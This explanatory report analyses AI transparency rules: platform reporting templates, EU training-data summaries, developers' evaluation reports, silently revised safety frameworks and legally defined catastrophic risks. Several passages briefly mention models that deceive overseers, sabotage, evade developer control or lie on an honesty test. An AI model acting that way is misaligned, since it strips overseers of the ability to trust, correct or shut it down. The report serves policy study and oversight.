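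The easiest error to understand is in YouTube's user numbers. Platforms must say how many people and businesses use them each month in each EU country, and should count each one only once. YouTube reported 47 million for the Netherlands. Trujillo and colleagues compared this with a deliberately generous estimate of everyone who could count as a user:

- 18 million residents, including babies;
- 8.5 million businesses;
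- 2 million foreign tourists in an average month.

Residents, businesses and tourists add up to 28.5 million, so YouTube's figure of 47 million would be 65% too high even if all of them had used YouTube. Google says in its own report that the number should generally not exceed residents plus businesses, which would be 26.5 million. It blames possible overcounting on privacy protections that limit how it tracks people across devices, but the figures are for signed-in users, whom it should find easier to recognise.

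The error doesn't change YouTube's legal status, because platforms face stricter rules once they have 45 million users in the EU, and YouTube reported 479 million. But a platform close to the threshold could fall on either side of it depending on how it counted users.

Readers could find this error because the law requires a number for each country and population figures are public. The machine-readable format didn't help them find it, since YouTube had left the numbers out of the file. The format was much more useful for comparing reports with the database, because researchers could now use software to do this for all eight platforms at once.

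The template also made it harder to rely on a flattering statistic. Platforms have to report both the accuracy of their automated moderation (the share of its decisions that are correct) and its recall (the share of rule-breaking content it catches). Suppose 100 posts out of 10,000 break the rules. A system that flags nothing is right about the other 9,900, so it is 99% accurate, but its recall is zero. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy and 0.15% recall for users' content, but 99.96% recall for advertisements. The two recall figures are so far apart that YouTube may have calculated them differently, but a reader who had seen only the accuracy figure would have had no reason to ask about this.

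Some fields in the template still allowed uninformative answers. Each database record has to state the type of content, but Pinterest chose "other" for all of its records and labelled 99.7% of them "Pin", its name for anything posted on the site. A reader therefore can't tell whether it removed an image or a video. X marked nearly all its decisions as made without automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X made them on the day the content appeared.

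They recommend that software check every report before publication. This would catch wrong language codes and missing user numbers, but not a correctly formatted number that a platform had calculated wrongly. To address such errors, they want the Commission to define terms such as "partially automated" more precisely.

The study can't show how much the templates improved reporting, because it did not measure the same things before July 2025. It does show that several problems found in earlier research persisted. For example, since the database opened, X has sent it records only about illegal content, even though X's own reports include millions of other actions.

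### Training-data summaries under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a six-page template that the AI Office released in July 2025. The template does not cover safety tests. The requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, and the office gained the power to enforce it a year later.

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) turned the template into 242 checks. They scored the answers much as STREAM's graders do, but gave more weight to the important fields. By January 2026 they had found only five documents to grade, and none came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

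The best summary, for the Swiss Apertus models, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The worst document, for Microsoft's Phi-4, scored 33% and 25%. In it, Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained the model on public data by stating that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Microsoft had not labelled the document as an official summary, so may not have meant it as one.

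Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published five days after enforcement began, criticised most developers for "trying to box-tick their way out of actual compliance obligations". Most developers named Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without giving the version they had used. Under the template, developers should list the websites their own software collected data from, but none had done so.

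By early December the total had risen to 80, according to AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an online tracker by the same team. The researchers had graded 64 of these. For transparency, 46 received a C or C+, 15 scored higher and three scored lower. For usefulness, 27 received D+ or lower. No summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta scored above C+ on either measure. The researchers also listed 46 models that they believed needed a summary but could not find one for.

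These grades reflect the researchers' own view of what a good summary contains. The researchers treated optional fields as compulsory, so a C does not prove that a developer broke the law. Some high scorers also had less to report. Bria AI, for example, trained its model only on licensed data, which the template covers in relatively little detail, and the researchers did not count fields that did not apply.

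The template partly caused the vague answers. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises it for accepting broad ranges where a precise figure is possible. Blankvoort and colleagues found that its open-ended questions led developers to answer in such different forms that the summaries were hard to compare.

California's AB 2013 requires similar information without a template. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) calls the early disclosures there vague too. OpenAI's disclosure lists broad sources, such as publicly available internet data and licensed datasets. Nobody seems to have graded the Californian and European documents on the same scale, which would be a useful test of the template because some companies have written both.

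Orr also argues that more detailed summaries would still leave out why a developer chose its data. A list of websites could help a newspaper find out whether a developer had copied its articles, but it would not show somebody why the developer had included so little text in their language.

### What the better cases have in common

No study has isolated what makes one template work better than another, but YouTube's data on advertisements illustrates why definitions matter. Its database records 48.98 million actions against advertisements and its report gives 48.25 million, a difference of less than 2%. Yet the two sources differ widely on how many of those actions involved automation. Actions are easy to count, but two teams could reasonably disagree about whether software or a person made a decision.

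Even a short phrase in a template can let authors leave something out. The CONSORT checklist has an item for reporting, "if done", who in the trial did not know which patients received which treatment. Blanco and colleagues suspect that some authors read this as permission to say nothing when everybody knew. They recommend deleting "if done" so that authors would have to report that everybody knew.

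A template also works better when somebody needs the answers. Medical researchers who combine the results of many trials have to judge how biased each one might be, which they can't do if a report omits how patients were assigned to treatments. They are likely to notice the omission, while an editor who only checks that the form is attached will not. American food labels had no such reader. Shen and colleagues report that the two federal agencies responsible for the labels stopped trying to verify them through random samples. From 1998 to 2008, the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

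Companies may disclose less if there is no penalty for doing so, even when they know outsiders will compare them. Seven AI developers scored lower in 2025 than in 2024 on Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Meta fell 29 points and Mistral fell 37, although the index had also changed some of its indicators.

The threat of fines probably contributed to the rise in training-data summaries from five to 80 within a year, though developers also released new models in that time. It has improved the summaries' quality less. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. The requests included questions about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If the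 office fines only developers that publish no summary, those that have published a vague one will have little reason to improve it.

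## How informative are AI evaluation reports so far?

In spring 2025, neither the EU's nor California's reporting duties applied yet, and nobody had published a template for dangerous capability evaluations. Even the most detailed model reports from that time left out much of what a reader needed. The leading developers' 2026 reports contain plenty of specific information, but each company chose different details to report, and it is hard to tell how much of this information is due to the new rules.

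### Three reports from before the rules

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used STREAM to score OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report on their leading model, or had written too little about chemical and biological tests to be scored.

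For most tests, two of the three researchers independently rated the report against each applicable criterion and noted the passages they relied on. All three then met to resolve disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote. Before finalising the ratings, they sent them to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections. Because of time constraints, only one researcher initially assessed the Gemini report, though all three later reviewed it.

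| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly satisfied | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Selected LAB-Bench biology tasks (its highest count) | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology troubleshooting, and a test of weapons-related knowledge (its joint highest) | 5 of 19 | 26% |

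These counts are generous, because a partly satisfied criterion counts as much as a fully satisfied one.

The researchers also combined the best answers to each criterion from across the reports. This composite at least partly satisfied 16 of 23 criteria (70%), eight of them fully. STREAM has 28 criteria, but the total here may be lower because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders. None of the tests in the table came close to 70%, so the developers could have improved their reports considerably by copying one another's best answers.

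For example, all three companies used a version of the same virology test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its scores but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline but no confidence intervals. A shared form with a line for each would have made both gaps obvious.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to worry about. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison favours Gemini on the virology test, because the experts took a harder version. Even so, the added scores gave readers evidence of roughly expert-level performance, which the original comparison did not provide.

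None of the three reports satisfied the other seven criteria. No developer gave an example question from a test, a full account of its elicitation, or a concrete description of what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, reported a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without an example, a reader can't tell whether the questions required facts from a textbook or a plan with several difficult steps.

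Developers may have had good reasons for some of these omissions. A sample question could help an attacker or end up in another model's training data, and elicitation methods can be commercially valuable. But OpenAI had already published a biology question with the sensitive parts removed in 2024, so developers can show readers what a test is like without revealing much. The third omission is harder to justify on these grounds. Anthropic published a threshold for each test, and OpenAI set "indicative thresholds" internally, but neither explained what combination of results would have changed its conclusion.

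McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in August 2025, after all three reports came out, so these omissions don't reflect developers ticking its boxes or ignoring it. The scores are a baseline for later comparisons and don't show how a template affects reporting. The three researchers who assigned them also helped write STREAM, so they had a view about what a good report contains. They acknowledge that reasonable observers could disagree with some of their ratings.

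### How two equal scores hid an improvement

The virology test also shows a problem that even a complete report can have. In the Virology Capabilities Test, designed by the evaluation group SecureBio, a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question, and its new model, o3, and its earlier model, o1, both scored 59%. A reader could reasonably conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at this work.

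SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, in which a model must pick out every correct statement in a list. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may be saturated, meaning that better models no longer score higher on it.

The harder version can also exaggerate progress. Suppose each question has five statements and a model must judge all five correctly. If it is right about each statement 81% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get 0.81⁵, or 35%, of the questions right. A model that is right 85% of the time will get 44%. An improvement of four percentage points on individual statements would therefore be enough to explain the nine-point difference between o1 and o3. Only the harder version shows that o3 had improved, and neither pair of scores directly measures how much more it could help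 somebody in a laboratory.

OpenAI's figures were correct, and it told readers which format it had used. It could not have cited SecureBio's recommended version, which came out after the o3 report. A field for reporting departures from the standard method would probably not have helped, because OpenAI could truthfully have answered that no standard had been published yet. STREAM's criterion on results under alternative testing conditions would have been more likely to expose the difference. If OpenAI had also run the test in a harder format, it might have noticed that the two models were no longer tied.

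### The same items in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) can be used to compare more recent reports. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Its staff summarised what each company had published about the same set of items, in effect filling in a template for them. The table below compares five developers on elicitation and on their conclusions about chemical and biological weapons.

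| Developer and model | Reported elicitation | Conclusion on chemical and biological risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Extended reasoning, specialist biology tools, versions without refusal training, ten trials per challenge on one hacking test | Hard to be confident about the lower threshold, so strong safeguards required; below the higher threshold |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 12 attempts per hacking challenge and four on a protein task, computer and browser access, versions with fewer refusals for outside testers | "High" but below "Critical" |
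| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Extended reasoning; for further details, a reference to the report on Gemini 3 Pro | Below the alert threshold and the first critical level |
| Meta, Muse Spark | One to 30 attempts per hacking challenge, command-line tools, versions with fewer refusals | "High risk" without safeguards, "moderate or lower" with them |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Versions without safeguards | No risk level given |

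The institute found no account of elicitation from the other four companies: DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. The table relies on the institute's summaries, so the original reports may contain details missing from those summaries.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta gave readers much more than Larkfield's empty answer about "industry best practice", but their details are still hard to compare. On hacking tests, Anthropic reported the average success rate for a single attempt, while OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. A model that solves a certain type of challenge in 20% of its attempts would score 20% with one attempt, about 93% with 12, and 99.9% with 30. A field for a single score would hide this difference. Meta's approach is the most useful here because readers can see how the score rises with more attempts.

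Google DeepMind's reference to its earlier report is more ambiguous. If the company tested Gemini 3.1 Pro the same way as Gemini 3 Pro, not repeating the description saved everyone time. But readers have to assume that the methods stayed the same, including any that the testers should have updated for a more capable model. One sentence saying what had changed, or that nothing had, would have made this clear.

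The conclusions about risk are even harder to compare than the elicitation. OpenAI's "High" and Meta's "high risk" belong to different scales, and Meta's final rating accounts for safeguards. The developers also used different methods to reach their conclusions. OpenAI set numerical thresholds in advance for the tests most relevant to its "Critical" level, and GPT-5.5 scored below them. Anthropic relied partly on nine biology experts and two chemistry experts, who found that Claude Opus 4.7 was good at combining published research but weak at tasks that needed new ideas. Google DeepMind judged that its model gave accurate and actionable information, but that its instructions for the critical stages of an attack were not complete enough.

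Each of these is a real reason that the developer could not have given if the tests had gone differently. Readers can check OpenAI's conclusion against a number, but they have to trust Google DeepMind about what counts as "complete enough". Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute complained that thresholds across the industry are rarely numerical. Anthropic's admission that it could not be confident about its lower threshold is at least as informative as a number would be, because it shows that the tests did not settle the question.

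Some types of evidence disappeared between one report and the next. In a human uplift trial, researchers compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. None of the nine companies reported such a trial for the model in the index. Anthropic had run trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for 4.7, and OpenAI had not mentioned a randomised trial since its report on GPT-5. Running a trial for every small update would be slow and expensive, so leaving them out may have been sensible. A fixed list of test types would still help, because someone who read only the latest report wouldn't otherwise know that the trials were missing.

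The institute also surveyed the companies, and some types of question drew more informative answers than others. Asked about limits on outside testers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta said in almost identical words that testers got higher quotas than customers but were still capped. The wording probably comes from a multiple-choice option. It lets readers compare the three answers easily, but doesn't tell them how high the caps were or whether any tester reached them. The answers to a question about timing were more useful. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished only after it had put the model into broad internal use, whereas Meta's finished before such use.

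### Compliance under California's law

Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that an existing system card can satisfy SB 53, so the law gives developers little reason to write a new kind of report. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the law also dropped a requirement to disclose testing details that had been in an earlier, vetoed bill. Much of the detail in the 2026 system cards therefore goes beyond what California requires, and little of it can be credited to the law. It would also be hard for a developer to fall short of the law's requirements.

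The law is stricter about safety frameworks, in which developers set risk thresholds and promise to act when a model crosses them. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it. The first prominent dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold.

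The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating should have triggered extra safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading of its framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI argued that a model needed the extra safeguards only if it could also work independently over long periods. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, notes that OpenAI says it has no robust way to test for that ability.

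OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of its system card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, which gave its critics evidence they could use. The vagueness was in the framework, where OpenAI had written the rule so loosely that it could decide what the rule meant when a new model was ready for release. Nobody independent had to agree before the launch. This resembles Edelman's account of companies giving a law its meaning, except that OpenAI had also written the rule.

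Precise thresholds make breaches easier to see. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding, but anyone could see that the score was too high. Drew also reported the breach in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. That may be progress, or xAI may have worked on the model until it passed. Readers can't tell which from a single score just below a published threshold.

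Thresholds with serious consequences can also put pressure on the people who run the tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, said earlier versions created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". According to Gallagher, Karnofsky does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. In version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

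Anthropic also produced the clearest example of a separate document written to comply with the law. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Anthropic says the framework covers its risk categories, capability tiers and approach to safeguards, and that much of it is based on existing practice. Gallagher finds it much thinner than the voluntary policy because it defines the tiers without tying any binding safeguards to them.

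This roughly matches what critics of mandatory disclosure predict, which is that the text that carries legal liability will promise the least. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a cautious lawyer would advise any company to promise little in that text. But Anthropic kept publishing the longer document, so readers still got more than the legal minimum. A regulator who checks only the compliance framework could find a company fully compliant even though the framework commits it to very little.

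Thresholds do sometimes have consequences. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that its forthcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that the company had paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls (Fortune, 2026). This is good evidence that frameworks are more than paperwork, although OpenAI both set the threshold and decided that Astra had reached it.

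California has no systematic way to check such decisions, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The state has also not settled what a good framework looks like. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

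### Changes that readers have to find for themselves

A report that a model is "below the threshold" is informative only if the reader knows the threshold. Suppose Larkfield raises its threshold on the virology test from 50% to 60%. A new model that scores 55% would have been above last year's threshold but is below this year's, and a reader who missed the change could think the new model is safer.

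*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often developers tell readers about such changes. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of 12 developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible person, strength, disclosure or consequences. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone reading only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn what had changed and in which direction.

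Eight of the 12 revisions came with an account. The other four were all by xAI, which published none.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
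| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| Total | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 |

Developers left 30% of the changes out of their accounts and announced another 34% only partly, for example by stating that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive without identifying which ones. Zhu calls both groups silent under a strict standard, for a total of 64%.

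Changes that developers announce only in part come closest to box-ticking. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU Code asks for a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A developer could satisfy either duty with a vague line about a whole group of commitments, leaving readers to compare two long documents to find the actual changes.

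Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once referred to "substantially accelerating" progress, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an illustration. Although the company's announcement of the revision described its capability levels as "sharpened", the new wording referred only to historical rates and gave no number.

Zhu found that, under the strict standard, developers were silent about 70% of the commitments they weakened or removed, compared with 52% of those they strengthened. Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. The frameworks did not necessarily become weaker overall, because that figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If all of these counted as strengthening, the share of changes that weakened a framework would fall to 48%.

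Longer accounts of changes did not help much, but more itemised ones may have. Microsoft published six items for 21 changes, and 86% of the changes were silent under the strict standard. OpenAI published 12 items for 42 changes, and 57% were silent. The best accounts were redlines, which are copies of the text with every edit marked. Anthropic published redlines for five of its revisions but not for its largest. Zhu checked one in full and found that it marked all five material changes, including two that a reader of Anthropic's other notes would have missed.

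The legal duties have had no visible effect on silence so far. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and 67% for the five completed afterwards. Only two companies appear in both groups. Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. There are too few revisions to show that the duty failed or that it made companies vaguer.

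The study's coding is a substantial weakness because a Claude model first classified each change and Zhu was the only person who checked the results. When two other Claude models classified a sample of 50 commitments, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was fully or partly announced, and agreement was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. They differed less on the overall strict rate for the sample, which was 52% and 55% by the models' classifications and 58% by Zhu's. The rate also depends on how finely the text is divided, and it falls from 64% to 49% if each section counts once. It seems safe to conclude that developers left a large share of changes unclear, but not that the share is exactly two-thirds.

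### What the indices measure

Readers without time to compare documents may use a published score instead. In the summer 2026 index, a panel of seven experts graded the nine companies on a scale where 4.0 is an A. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. The other five scored below 1. The top three companies each received a C+ for risk assessment, the part that covers dangerous capability evaluations.

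These grades cover safety practices, and reporting is only one part of what they measure. A company could lower its grade by honestly reporting that it had weakened a commitment. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims, and that it is hard to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that doesn't disclose good ones. The evidence stops in June, so the grades predate the current leading models.

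The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure more directly. The first edition, in 2023, used public information about ten companies. In 2024, researchers asked companies to submit reports. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies disclosed new information in these reports and set up internal processes to prepare them. This is some of the best evidence that a common set of questions can get developers to disclose information they would not otherwise publish. Scores fell in 2025, which suggests that the effect may not last without a legal duty to disclose.

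### What only the AI Office can see

Outsiders can't read what may be the most important reports, the full Model Reports that developers send to the AI Office under the EU Code. The Code requires a public summary only where necessary, so a reader who finds none can't tell whether the company broke its commitment or decided a summary wasn't necessary.

The Code requires developers to provide random samples, an account of elicitation and the limits of their safety justification, which happen to cover the three omissions that Reed and colleagues highlighted in the 2025 reports. If developers have met these requirements properly, the AI Office now has the evidence that public readers lacked. The office also receives each update to a signatory's framework within five business days, so it could repeat Zhu's analysis for every signatory.

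Nobody outside the office and the companies can check whether the samples are random, whether the accounts of elicitation are specific, or whether officials have sent back any inadequate reports. Based on the public evidence, a developer might be sending the office hundreds of pages that it considers too sensitive to publish, or little more than its public system card.

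## Which risk categories are written into AI law, and how can they be changed?

Even the most detailed Model Report covers only the risks its developer looked for. The EU Code requires every signatory to assess four risks and to search for others. California, New York and Illinois instead define a single term, "catastrophic risk", and each legislature would have to pass a new statute to change the definition.

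### What is on the lists

Appendix 1.4 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, describes the four specified systemic risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model makes attacks or accidents easier to cause, or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for example because it deceives them or improves itself.
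- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model helps somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

These descriptions are broad, and most of their examples follow the word "including", which the Code's glossary defines as introducing a minimum set. A model's escape from human control in a way the drafters did not foresee would probably still count as loss of control.

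To find other risks, a signatory starts from five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives examples, such as major accidents, harm to public mental health and concentration of power. The signatory then decides which of the risks it has found are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale.

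California's definition is narrower. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
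- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people could get in similar form from a source other than an AI model. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it.

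New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) repeats this definition almost word for word. Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed its bill on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two.

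An earlier version of SB 53 set the figure at 100 people rather than 50, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's original bill also used 100, according to McKay's *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks*.

The table applies the two approaches to some hypothetical dangers. It assumes that each could cause enough harm to meet the states' figures.

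| Danger | EU Code | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon | Specified risk | Covered |
| A model attacks a power grid without supervision | Specified risk | Covered |
| A model helps a criminal attack a power grid, under the criminal's close supervision | Specified risk | Probably not covered |
| A model persuades millions of voters to believe a false story | Specified risk | Not covered |
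| Heavy use of a model damages many people's mental health | Developer must consider it | Not covered |

In the third row, the states' wording on cyberattacks applies only when no human meaningfully oversees the model, so it seems to leave out a model that makes a human hacker far more effective. The harm must also come from a single incident. If criminals used a model for 10,000 separate frauds of $200,000 each, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. A court might treat a coordinated campaign as one incident, but the statutes don't settle the point.

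### Four things that can go out of date

A rule can fall behind because its list of risks, threshold for concern, test methods or report format is out of date. Different documents set each of these, and current laws make some much harder to change than others.

The three states fix their lists of risks in statute, while the EU's four specified risks are in the Code, which applies only to companies that sign it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, and xAI as a signatory to the safety chapter only. Meta is not listed. A company that hasn't signed must still assess systemic risks under the AI Act, but it hasn't committed to the Code's four categories.

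"Threshold" can mean either the scale of harm that counts as catastrophic, which the state laws fix, or the level of capability that should cause concern, which the developer decides. Larkfield's 50% on its virology test is the second kind, and neither the Code nor the state laws would have required the company to choose 50% over 40% or 60%. For each of the four specified risks, the Code does require measurable tiers that refer to the model's capabilities and include at least one the model has not reached. A developer whose new model reaches the highest tier therefore has to add a higher one.

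Test methods are the least fixed. The Code requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art" and gives examples, from question sets to human uplift trials, but does not prescribe a benchmark. The methods that satisfy this requirement should change as the science improves. The state laws let developers choose their methods.

The format of reports is also loose, since the Code and the state laws list what reports should contain but don't prescribe a form for the test results. Illinois may go a little further, since the engrossed version of its General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final act, would require developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format.

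A detailed template could also unintentionally lock developers into one evaluation method. A field for "percentage of questions answered correctly" suits a benchmark but not a human uplift trial. If the form had no field for the trial's results, a developer might keep running the benchmark long after researchers had stopped trusting it.

### Who can change what

| Route | What it can change | Timing |
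|---|---|---|
| New state statute | Anything in that state's law, including the list of risks | For SB 53, just under nine months from introduction to signature |
| Delegated act under the EU AI Act | The computing threshold for the strictest duties | No fixed date |
| Review of the EU Code | Anything in the Code, including the four specified risks | At least every two years |
| Guidance from the Commission or AI Office | How developers should apply the existing text | Any time |
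| Technical standards | Mainly test methods and report formats | Often several years |
| A developer's own framework | Capability thresholds, test methods and any additional risks | Any time, with a review at least yearly |

California has the earliest scheduled review, but it doesn't cover the list of risks. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the three definitions that determine which companies the law covers: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department has no duty to review the definition of catastrophic risk, and the legislature can ignore its recommendations.

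New York and Illinois will start their reviews later, but those reviews can cover more. From 1 January 2028, an office in New York's Department of Financial Services must publish a yearly report that includes any updates it recommends to the act, so it could propose a new category of risk. The Illinois bill gave the state's emergency management agency a similar duty from 1 January 2029. Both agencies can only recommend changes to the statute. New York's office can also consider adding reporting requirements through its rulemaking power. Such rules could change the format of reports without a new statute, but they probably could not redefine catastrophic risk.

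SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given a state agency more power. Amendments described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee would have let the agency update the bill's definition of covered models starting in 2027.

The EU's computing threshold is written into the AI Act itself, which presumes that a model has the most advanced capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can change this figure by delegated act, a type of secondary law that the European Parliament or the Council can block. In July 2025, the Code's chairs urged the Commission to address the threshold. They had written the safety chapter for about five to 15 companies. But they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years, so an outdated rule can cover too many models as well as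 too few.

The usual way to change the Code's four risks is through a review of the Code. A delegated act on computing power would not alter them. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code, last updated on 20 July 2026, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. The Code appeared on 10 July 2025, so the first review should come by about mid-2027. The office may also arrange formal updates in response to new technology, changes in risks or experience with the rules.

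The chairs wanted a more definite mechanism. According to the European Commission, their March 2025 draft included an appendix of recommendations to the AI Office on reviewing and adapting the Code. The final safety chapter has no such appendix, but in a separate statement the chairs asked for regular reviews, such as every two years, and for emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases. The Commission adopted the two-year interval. Its questions and answers mention a possible "streamlined process" but no emergency procedure.

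The Commission might also be able to replace the Code, though that would be a drastic way to add one missing risk. Article 56 of the AI Act, quoted in Taylor Wessing (2025), lets the Commission set common rules through an implementing act if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. The Commission and the member states' AI Board found this Code adequate in 2025, but CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the decision does not rule out a later reassessment.

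The text already contains a much quicker route. When signatories search for additional risks, they must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, the EU's scientific panel of independent experts, and other initiatives that the office has endorsed. If officials noticed a new danger, they could tell every signatory that same month. Developers would then have to consider it, but each could still conclude that the risk was not systemic.

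Technical standards are slower to produce. interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* explains that European standards bodies would normally have supplied the detail missing from the AI Act, but the EU turned to a code partly because their process can take years. In the United States, a new testing standard could spread without changing the statutes, because large developers must describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. But a developer could satisfy that duty by describing a very limited approach.

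### Does a fixed list lock in mistakes?

ARI makes the argument about lock-in most directly. It warns that without an agency able to adjust the rules, "Congress could lock in a standard that cannot keep up with an evolving technology." ARI is mainly concerned with which models and developers a federal law would cover, and with what their frameworks and incident reports would contain. Applied to risk categories, the argument has three premises:

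1. The list of risks is incomplete.
2. Developers test only for the risks on the list.
3. Capabilities grow faster than lawmakers can amend the list.

If all three are true, a dangerous capability could go untested for years while every developer complied with the law.

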